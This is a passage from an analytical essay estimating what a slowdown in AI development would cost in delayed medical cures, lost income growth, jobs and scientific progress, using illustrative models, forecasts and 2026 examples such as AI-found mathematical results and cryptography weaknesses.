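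Success rates are more informative. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. The phase 1 rate, about 88 percent, is far above the historical range of 40 to 65 percent given in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, but closer to the FDA's figure of 70 percent. The same review cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

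In Phase 2 trials, where a drug first has to show that it works, AI drugs have done about as well as others. But the sample is only ten drugs, of which four succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so AI could have doubled the usual rate or made it considerably worse.

The best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent). AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent without significantly increasing false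 alarms.

Earlier detection saves a life only if treatment works better than it would have later, so the trial also tracked cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 12 percent fewer of these in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, but the difference could be due to chance. These outcomes don't measure deaths directly. AI-supported screening probably prevents some deaths, but finding out how many will take years of follow-up.

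### Could AI get around the trials?

The best-known fast forecast is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that AI could compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, counted from when AI becomes powerful enough. In September 2026, Amodei forecast cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years of that date, or by roughly 2031 to 2036.

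The current drug pipeline provides a rough check on those dates. If testing and approval take five years, a drug has to enter phase 1 by about 2031 to be available in 2036, and now to be available in 2031. The candidates furthest along are for psoriasis, lung scarring and severe asthma. Curing most major diseases by 2031 would therefore require much faster trials than today's. 2036 is easier to defend, but a cure that arrived then would still take time to reach enough patients to have much effect on deaths.

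Piper's scenario of hundreds of millions of AI researchers leads to a similar forecast. That would multiply research effort more than a thousandfold, but progress would increase in proportion only if effort is what limits medicine. Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop, including four for discovery. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take 11 years.

People who expect AI to reduce deaths quickly can reasonably reply that those 11 years delay the first drugs but don't limit how many arrive afterwards. With enough patients and money, a thousand trials run in parallel would take no longer than one. And even after a decade of trials, a cancer cure that AI finds in 2035 would reach patients about 150 years before 2200, the date in Piper's example.

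Better choices could also matter more than faster ones. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, about 13 of every 100 would get through all the trials instead of 6 or 7, with no trial a day shorter. Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work. There is a statistical reason to agree with him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect:

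$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2}.$$

A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. If AI produced treatments as clearly effective as the COVID-19 vaccines, researchers could test them much faster than they test a typical drug now.

More speculatively, AI might simulate the human body well enough to replace some trials. Regulators would have to accept the simulations as a substitute, and they would presumably first want to see them predict the results of many real trials.

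Bostrom's support for part of the slow view carries some weight because he expects superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases. He doubts that the AI systems just before superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because many new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach enough of the world's population. He also thinks these systems could make life more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If death rates change sharply during that period, he expects them to rise.

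His main models nevertheless assume that the mortality hazard drops as soon as superintelligence arrives, which is hard to reconcile with his doubts about earlier AI systems. A superintelligence would also have to find out whether an anti-ageing drug does harm after 20 years, and people would have to make the drug and take it. It might be able to predict the harm from a deep enough understanding of the body. But this assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system could do so without experiments, and the record of AI-designed drugs can't show whether that is true.

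The record is also weak evidence about today's models. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, when AI was far weaker than it is now, and every drug that has completed phase 2 started from older tools. A phase 2 success rate of 40 percent therefore doesn't prove that AI will never do better. But the record is so out of date because trials take years, and trials of drugs designed with the models of 2026 will take years too. The slow view is more convincing about the next five years or so, but the case that AI could greatly reduce deaths is much stronger over a few decades.

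### A three-year delay with gradual uptake

When cures spread gradually, the deaths caused by a slowdown add up over many years. Suppose, again for illustration, that medicine from advanced AI prevents no deaths at first, and that the number it prevents each year rises evenly to 30 million over ten years, about half of all deaths today, then stays there. A slowdown delays this whole path by three years.

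At full speed, the rate after $t$ years is $3t$ million deaths prevented per year, so the total up to then is $1.5t^2$ million. With the slowdown, the total is $1.5(t-3)^2$ million. After five years, the totals are 37.5 million and 6 million, a difference of about 32 million.

| Years since the start of the faster path | Deaths prevented at full speed | Deaths prevented with slowdown | Additional deaths |
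| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13.5 million | 0 | 13.5 million |
| 5 | 37.5 million | 6 million | 31.5 million |
| 10 | 150 million | 73.5 million | 76.5 million |
| 13 | 240 million | 150 million | 90 million |
| 20 | 450 million | 360 million | 90 million |

By year 13 both paths prevent 30 million deaths a year, and the gap between them stops growing at 90 million deaths, or three years of the full benefit. Slower uptake would delay reaching that total but would not change it. If uptake took twenty years instead of ten, the slowdown would lead to only about 16 million additional deaths by year five, but the total would still reach 90 million in year 23. Counting only the first five years of the original example would miss almost two-thirds of the additional deaths.

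The example assumes that AI arrives safely on both paths, so the 90 million still has to be multiplied by the chance of that, as in the death-toll formula. It also assumes that a three-year slowdown delays every treatment by three years, which wouldn't be true in at least two situations.

### When the delay costs fewer lives

Delaying advanced AI may not cause extra deaths if hospitals can't test drugs as fast as existing models propose them. Suppose hospitals can start trials of 1,000 new drugs a year and existing models already suggest 1,500 equally promising ones. The queue grows by 500 drugs a year. A stronger model that suggested 5,000 a year would lengthen the queue without getting drugs to patients any sooner. Holding back that model for three years would then cause no extra deaths, at least until the queue ran out.

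A shortage of trial capacity probably reduces the harm from a slowdown but doesn't come close to eliminating it. IntuitionLabs quotes an estimate that about 80 percent of the cost of developing a drug falls in the clinical phase, so even free discovery would not pay for many more trials. But a stronger model could still help by choosing better drugs to test. If 6 or 7 percent of drugs succeed, 1,000 trials a year lead to about 65 new treatments. A model that doubled the success rate would raise that to 130 with the same hospitals and patients, so a three-year slowdown would delay about 195 treatments. Khairil and colleagues attribute failures in phases 2 and 3 mainly to complex biology, safety problems and drugs that don't work well enough, which suggests that good candidates are scarcer than candidates in general.

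A slowdown also causes fewer deaths if doctors would have had the treatment anyway. Suppose a cure would save a million people a year, and patients would receive it in 2035 with AI at full speed but in 2038 with a slowdown. The delay would lead to three million deaths if AI were the only route to the cure, but two million if ordinary research would produce it in 2037, and none if ordinary research would produce it by 2035. A slowdown need not delay AI-supported mammography, because the tool already exists and clinics can keep adopting it while frontier models aren't improving.

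This correction is large for diseases where ordinary medicine is making steady progress and small for ageing, where no treatment close to approval would restore old people to the health of 20-year-olds. The highest estimates of deaths depend on such a treatment. If one became likely without superintelligence, waiting would carry a much lower risk of death. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Postponing superintelligence for 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, because people would face five years at today's risk and 45 years at roughly a tenth of it.

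## Economic growth and scientific progress that arrive later

A slowdown would leave people poorer for a time than they could have been and delay some scientific discoveries. Unlike deaths, these losses are mostly temporary, but nearly everyone would share in them. If AI permanently raises the growth rate, however, incomes would remain lower than they would have been without the slowdown.

### How far a delay sets incomes back

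Suppose incomes grow at a rate $g_0$ without advanced AI and at a higher rate $g_1$ once people benefit from it, and that a slowdown makes those benefits arrive $D$ years late. From a starting income of $y_0$, income after $t$ years is $y(t)$ at full speed and, once the delay is over, $y_s(t)$ with the slowdown:

$$y(t)=y_0e^{g_1t},\qquad y_s(t)=y_0e^{g_0D}e^{g_1(t-D)}.$$

Dividing one by the other shows how far income falls short:

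$$\frac{y_s(t)}{y(t)}=e^{-(g_1-g_0)D}.$$

After the delay both economies grow at the same rate, so the percentage gap stays fixed, and in dollars it keeps widening. It can also be expressed as time. If the slower economy needs $L$ years at the rate $g_1$ to reach the point where the faster one already is, then $e^{g_1L}=e^{(g_1-g_0)D}$, and so

$$L=D\,\frac{g_1-g_0}{g_1}.$$

If AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 3 percent, a five-year delay leaves income about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, so the economy reaches each level of income 1.7 years late. If AI would raise growth to 10 percent, the same delay leaves income about 33 percent lower, a lag of 4 years. The lag is always shorter than the delay because the economy still grows at 2 percent in the meantime. It is longer in the second case because growth without AI is only a fifth of the 10 percent rate, compared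 with two-thirds of the 3 percent rate.

The gap closes if the boom is temporary. Suppose growth of 10 percent lasts for twenty years and then falls back to 2 percent. The delayed economy is 33 percent behind in year 20, but it still has five years of its own boom left, and by year 25 it has caught up. The long-run gap therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up growth permanently or raises incomes once to a higher level.

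Growth would not jump overnight either. If it rises gradually, the income gap at any date is roughly the extra growth the faster economy had over the previous $D$ years. A slowdown therefore lowers incomes only slightly while AI's effect on growth is small, and much more once that effect is large.

### Forecasts from almost nothing to a singularity

AI is already raising US GDP, but so far mostly by adding to demand, through data centre construction and the stock market boom that came with it. In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data centres account for about 0.3 percent of today's GDP, or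 0.6 percent including the stock market boom. The data centres' share is low because companies import most of the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small.

A slowdown that ended the building boom and wiped out the stock gains might therefore cost the US roughly that 0.6 percent fairly soon. This loss would be separate from the cost of delayed benefits. Some of the money and labour would go back into housing, where investment fell in the third quarter as data centres crowded out home building.

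The lowest forecasts multiply the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula with different inputs and reach very different results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results as roughly 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for Acemoglu and 0.5 to 1.3 points for Aghion and Bunel. It also cites two 2025 estimates. The OECD expects 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI, and Arnon, using the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. On Acemoglu's estimate, a five-year delay would lower incomes by about a third of one percent.

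Karger and colleagues also surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast only 3.5 percent.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think annual growth of 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and that rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely. They suggest asking how rich people will be in fifteen years before guessing at a growth rate. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich by then, while making them ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent a year. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15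 percent in every year through 2033.

Other economists' models can produce both slow and fast growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents scenarios in which US growth in 2030 is 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent, depending on how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how automation has contributed to growth since 1950 and uses the results to project future growth. If the past pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 9.6 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

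The highest forecasts are for explosive growth. An economy cannot quickly turn its income into more workers, but it can buy more computers, and if computers can do any job, they produce the income to buy still more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives explosive growth from standard models in which new ideas raise productivity. In Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory, fully automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still do all the research. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that growth could then rise towards 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical rate of improvement in computing hardware. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy with fully automated software research and 5 percent automation of research elsewhere.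 Growth in the simulation becomes infinite, which is called a singularity, within six years.

People inside AI companies often expect fast growth too. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by 2040. In RAND's more modest simulations for 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to growth.

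The table shows what a five-year delay would do under several of these forecasts. Its figures are based on 2 percent growth without AI and a permanent jump to the forecast rate with it.

| Forecast | Growth with AI | Income after a five-year delay | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median in the survey by Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 2.5% lower | 1.0 year |
| Economists in the same survey, if AI advances rapidly | 3.5% | 7% lower | 2.1 years |
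| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 10–14% lower | 2.5–3.0 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if all machines improve like computers | 9.6% | 32% lower | 4.0 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% | 49% lower | 4.4 years |
| Bayesian Investor | 30% | 75% lower | 4.7 years |

The forecasts differ by a factor of thirty in how many dollars of income would be lost, but by less than a factor of five in how many years progress would lag.

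### What the forecasters disagree about

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to whether weak links seriously constrain growth. Economists use the term for tasks that hold back everything else. For example, an architect with AI might draw up a house in a second, but somebody still has to lay the bricks.

Jones and Tonetti give a simple formula for how much they matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy, while nothing else changes. Output then multiplies by

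$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with $\sigma=0.5$, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

If AI does the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, GDP rises by less than 20 percent with $\sigma=0.3$, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, by 50 percent with $\sigma=0.5$, and to more than triple its original level with $\sigma=0.75$. Nobody has observed an economy where cognitive work is free, so economists have to infer $\sigma$ from much smaller changes. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. At one or above, the formula puts no limit on output.

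The number of weak links that remain also matters. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity still leaves output finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the other 5 percent. They suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

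Researchers also disagree about how much automated research would speed up growth. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, it raises labour productivity by well under one percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work. That figure is probably too low, since the paper states that it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek also helped produce the six-year singularity result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a huge number of AI researchers helps only as far as they can divide up the work and usefully combine the results. It still expects a technological explosion, but probably later.

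Better AI alone may not settle these arguments. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about AI's capabilities but doubt it will bring double-digit growth. Such growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on what AI produces, enough investment by firms to produce it, an explosion in technology from automated research, and no cyber incidents that destroy a lot of wealth. They expect at least some of these conditions to fail.

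For the next ten years or so, a growth rate of 3 to 5 percent seems easier to defend than either extreme. The lowest estimates are based on what models could do around 2023, and AI has improved far beyond that. The highest estimates assume that AI will spread through the economy far faster than earlier technologies did, or that automated research will speed itself up enough to overcome the bottlenecks. So far, AI's effect on productivity is small. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Jones's latest work, which accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly. Beyond the next decade or two, explosive growth is much harder to rule out.

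### A dollar in a poor country

Nearly all these forecasts are for rich countries, mainly the United States, but losing a dollar does more harm to someone poor. Economists often assume that an extra dollar adds well-being in proportion to $c^{-\gamma}$, where $c$ is a person's consumption and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as consumption rises. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. A dollar is then worth about 50 times as much to a person there as to an American if $\gamma=1$ (logarithmic utility), and about 2,500 times if $\gamma=2$.

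But a delay takes a percentage of each person's income, not a fixed number of dollars. Losing 5 percent hurts a rich person and a poor person equally under logarithmic utility, but it hurts the poor person 50 times as much with $\gamma=2$. So if AI would raise growth by the same percentage everywhere, most of the harm from a delay could fall on countries that account for very little of the lost GDP.

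It is doubtful that AI would raise growth everywhere. Karger and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz's warning that AI could concentrate profits in the most developed economies and close off the routes by which poorer countries grew rich in the twentieth century. If so, delaying AI would cost poor countries less, and might even help some of them. Good AI tutors would help poor countries where villages lack teachers, but today's models can already teach, and slowing the development of more advanced models need not make existing ones unavailable.

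### Jobs and disruption

A slowdown also postpones or softens some harm, which should be subtracted from the loss. AI may put many people out of work before they can find other work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by 2030, and nearly 18 percent among people from cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work. Wages in these occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher.

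Unemployment in this model depends on how fast AI displaces workers compared with how fast other occupations can absorb them. Changing occupation is hard even in good times. Only about 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive work, and among managers and professionals only about 10 percent do.

The speed of displacement therefore makes a large difference to how much work people lose. Suppose AI forces 20 million people to change occupation, and other occupations can absorb 4 million a year. If AI displaces them over two years, 12 million are out of work at the end of that time, and people lose 30 million years of work before the last of them finds a job in year five. If AI displaces them over four years, the number out of work peaks at 4 million, and people lose 10 million years of work, two-thirds less than if it happened over two years.

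If AI were halted for three years and the same two-year wave of job losses followed, the halt would not reduce the harm to workers unless they and their governments used the time to prepare. Slower progress is much better for workers than a pause followed by a rush to catch up.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants to gain this kind of time without necessarily slowing AI, for example by insuring workers against having to take lower-paid jobs and giving employers tax incentives not to lay people off. There is some evidence that helping displaced workers can be effective. Karger and colleagues cite a study of a US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000. If such programmes can handle most of the disruption, a slowdown should be credited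 only with easing the rest. The programmes would be less effective if AI left many people permanently without work, which Amodei thinks is possible. In that case, delay would give people more years of employment and more time to decide how to live without it.

If a slowdown delayed AI progress in the scenarios by one year, US GDP in 2030 would be lower by about one year's worth of the extra growth from AI.

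| Scenario | GDP lost in 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 without the slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 0.4%, or $0.1 trillion | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 3.3%, or $1.2 trillion | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 12.5%, or $5.6 trillion | 11.9% |

Normal unemployment is 3.8 percent, so in a labour force of about 170 million, the extreme scenario puts nearly 14 million more people out of work. The GDP figures already account for the output lost when these people don't work, but not for their distress or the damage to their families. If we value that harm at $100,000 a year per person, and the slowdown avoids all of it, the saving is $1.4 trillion a year, or a quarter of the GDP lost to the slowdown. In the substantial scenario, the saving is about a tenth of the lost GDP.

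The slowdown therefore still loses more money than it saves, but its net effect on well-being could be different. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Unless governments tax and redistribute these gains, people who live mainly on wages would lose little as a group from a delay, though an electrician would miss out on a large raise.

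Nobody knows whether disruption on this scale will happen. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on US jobs so far are small and mixed. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the same scenarios to the public, reports that some economists who reviewed the work doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. But in these scenarios large economic gains come with large job losses, so it would be inconsistent to combine the extreme scenario's GDP with the modest scenario's unemployment.

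### Thinking and experimenting

In some sciences, progress comes mainly from thinking. A mathematician needs little besides time and other people's papers, and a computer can often check the finished proof. In other sciences, people have to build a telescope, grow a crop or run a drug trial.

The lag formula shows why a slowdown would affect these fields so differently. Let $f$ be the share of a field's time that goes into thinking. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the field would progress $1/(1-f)$ times as fast as before. Putting that into the formula for $L$ gives

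$$L=D\left[1-(1-f)\right]=Df.$$

A one-year delay would set back a field that is 95 percent thinking by more than eleven months, and a field that is 30 percent thinking by less than four months. This is a simplification, because better thinking also leads to better experiments, and AI may eventually run laboratories. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models that apply the idea of weak links to research as a whole.

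The results of autumn 2026 show how fast the thinking sciences can now move. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presented Anthropic's own refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input.

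The same month, OpenAI published slightly faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies (Scott Aaronson, October 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November, it proved how fast the Fourier transform can be in a standard model of computation. A signal of length $n$ needs about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations, compared with about $n\log n$ for the familiar method (Andreas Maier, December 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*). For a million data points, that is about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors, which could easily cancel the saving in practice. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also appeared in November and was found with AI.

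It is now hard to argue that a year of frontier progress yields little in mathematics. Two companies refuted the same hypothesis at about the same time, which suggests that such results come quickly once models are good enough. A slowdown a year earlier would therefore probably have delayed them by most of a year. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. That may remain true in much of science, but Anthropic's account of its algorithm makes it seem less certain in mathematics.

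Getting these theorems a year late would still have been a modest loss. Computer scientists would have spent another year building on a false hypothesis, and many curious people would have waited longer for an answer. Almost nobody would be poorer or sicker now. Productivity had barely changed by the time AI was solving famous open problems, as the idea of weak links implies. Existing models can also keep proving theorems during a slowdown, so only results that need a stronger model have to wait.

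### Counting a discovery once

The medical, economic and scientific losses from a slowdown overlap, because most of the value of science reaches people as better health or higher income. If an estimate already includes the lives that a delayed cure would have saved and the income that a delayed battery would have created, adding a further sum for the discoveries themselves counts those benefits twice.

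Many growth forecasts already include the economic value of faster research, so adding that value separately would count it twice. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, for example, automated research causes the explosive growth.

Gains in health and income can also overlap. Suppose a new drug saves 1,000 lives a year, each valued at $10 million using the value of a statistical life. Patients pay $2 billion for the drug, and the company spends $0.5 billion making it. The net benefit is the $10 billion value of the lives saved minus the $0.5 billion production cost, or $9.5 billion. Patients receive $8 billion of that and the company receives $1.5 billion. Adding the $2 billion in sales to the $10 billion would count some of the benefit twice, because patients pay that $2 billion for the same health gains.

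Health is usually best counted in lives or QALYs, and income in dollars, excluding income from selling medicine. Jones also favors keeping health separate because longer lives are "in the same units" as the lives that a catastrophe would end, and their value does not fall as quickly as that of extra consumption.

The remaining losses from delayed science are understanding valued for its own sake and benefits that nobody pays for. Moll and Imas point out that GDP may not capture some of AI's benefits to people, such as free services. These losses are real but hard to price, and a few years' delay would rival millions of deaths or several percent of world income only if we valued knowledge very highly.

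### Discoveries that do harm

Some discoveries are worth less if they come early. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government first, and they see no immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, which both now plan to switch to in the first half of 2027.

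Here, time to prepare is valuable in itself. If attackers could exploit a weakness from 2027 and banks finish replacing the vulnerable algorithm in 2029, the banks are exposed for two years. A slowdown that keeps the weakness hidden until 2028 halves that time if the banks still finish in 2029. The difference could matter a great deal. As Jones explains, weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because an attacker who breaks one essential link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

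But the banks might not finish in 2029 if nobody had found the weakness, because the discovery has made people hurry. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid. If a one-year slowdown delays the discovery by a year and preparation by eight months, it shortens the exposure by only four months. If it delays both by a year, it doesn't shorten the exposure at all.

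Companies can also gain time by keeping a discovery secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing, without slowing other research. That works only until somebody else finds the same weakness. It may not work for long, because two companies have already found such weaknesses independently and frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A slowdown would extend that time if it covered the whole frontier, but not if only one company slowed down.

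AI research also helps defenders choose which encryption systems to switch to. In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several newer standards. One described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, November 2026). A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the US standards, though they expect the attack to improve. Without that work, banks would know less about which of the new systems are safe as they move to them.

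## How many years of benefit a slowdown removes

A five-year slowdown could delay AI's benefits by less than five years, because people can keep finding uses for existing models, some medical and scientific tools may be exempt, and progress may be unusually fast once the slowdown ends. The delay could also be much longer than five years if investors leave and don't return, or if a temporary measure turns into a permanent ban.

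### Using the models that already exist

AI can already do much more than most businesses use it for. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 UK businesses by telephone between January and April. It found that 32 percent used AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the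 next three.

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and how people use it a capability overhang. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), it compares subscribers to the same paid plan by how much reasoning its models do for them. A user at the 95th percentile gets seven times as much as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee gets 15 times as much. Even among active business users, 19 percent had never tried data analysis. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, called closing this gap "the biggest story in AI in 2026", according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026).

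OpenAI makes more money when people use its models more, so it has an interest in treating light use as a problem. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the figures show no effect on a country's economy, and that people who never analyse data with AI may not need to. Willison (2026) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who suspects that OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks a product with a clear market. If Evans is right, five more years with today's models would bring smaller benefits than the usage figures suggest.

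Businesses would adopt today's models even without a slowdown, so the unused potential of these models shortens the benefit delay only if businesses would have been too busy catching up to use newer ones. Suppose businesses are four years behind the frontier and can absorb one year's progress per year, however fast the frontier moves. If development halts for five years, they spend the first four catching up and the fifth waiting for something new, so the benefit delay is one year instead of five.

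But if each new model takes four years to spread regardless of what came before, releasing a model five years late delays its benefits by the full five years. Better models can also be easier to adopt. An agent that does a whole job may require less retraining than a chatbot that helps with parts of it, and people who already use a chatbot can get a new model as soon as the company switches it on. Existing models probably shorten the delay most in large organisations that have to rebuild their work around AI, and least for individuals.

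### Exempting medical and scientific tools

A slowdown could cover general-purpose frontier models but exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 and later models are also becoming useful for designing new proteins. If specialised tools delivered 40 percent of AI's medical benefits on time and the other 60 percent arrived five years late, the average delay would be three years.

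Some specialised tools are dangerous, however. A model as capable with viral genomes as chatbots are with language might help someone design a virus that could kill a large part of humanity. Researchers so far mostly make small changes to existing viruses, but many groups want to design viruses and other biological entities with much less reliance on existing ones. A blanket exemption for biology would cover some of the systems that most need control. Regulators could exempt a tool that reads mammograms without exempting one that designs viruses, but many tools fall in between, because knowing how a virus enters a cell helps people block it or make it more dangerous.

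Exemptions would also achieve less if medicine mainly needs general models. AI already speeds up the discovery of drug candidates, and most of the remaining time goes into testing. To shorten testing, a system might have to choose between candidates, design trials, find patients and plan factories. A system that could do all of this would in effect be a frontier model. If specialised tools can deliver only 10 percent of the medical benefits, exempting them reduces a five-year delay to four and a half years.

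Bostrom mentions a middle course of using a very capable general system for special purposes, such as research on ageing, without fully deploying it. This might bring some cures forward, but developers would have to build the system first, and a slowdown of all frontier development is supposed to delay that.

### Catching up afterwards

While companies are not allowed to train stronger models, chip makers can still improve chips and researchers can find better algorithms. When the slowdown ends, companies can use several years' improvements at once. Suppose AI stops improving for five years and then improves at twice the speed it would have without the halt, until it catches up. An AI system that would have arrived in year 2 arrives in year 6, four years late. One that would have arrived in year 8 arrives in year 9, and from year 10 nothing is late. People still lose a lot before then, but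 they are not permanently five years behind.

Algorithms would probably keep improving during a slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) explains that governments can control computing power more easily than research, because advanced chips come from a very specific supply chain while algorithmic work is hard to detect. Better algorithms make catching up easier, but they also weaken the slowdown because any chips that escape control can produce more dangerous AI. This may limit how long countries that distrust each other can maintain an agreement.

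Catching up quickly is also risky. Bostrom worries that unused hardware and algorithms could lead to an explosive advance, more dangerous than steady progress. (This overhang differs from OpenAI's, which consists of unused abilities in existing models.) People would also have had less time to learn from living with weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous models, and nobody could control them any more.

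Governments could reduce this danger by limiting the speed of progress after the slowdown, but benefits would then arrive later. At 1.25 times the normal speed, AI would take twenty years to make up a five-year delay, and at normal speed it would never catch up. Advocates of a slowdown who rely on a rapid catch-up to limit the lost benefits therefore have to accept more risk afterwards. That may still be worthwhile if safety researchers have used the time well, since they keep what they have learned.

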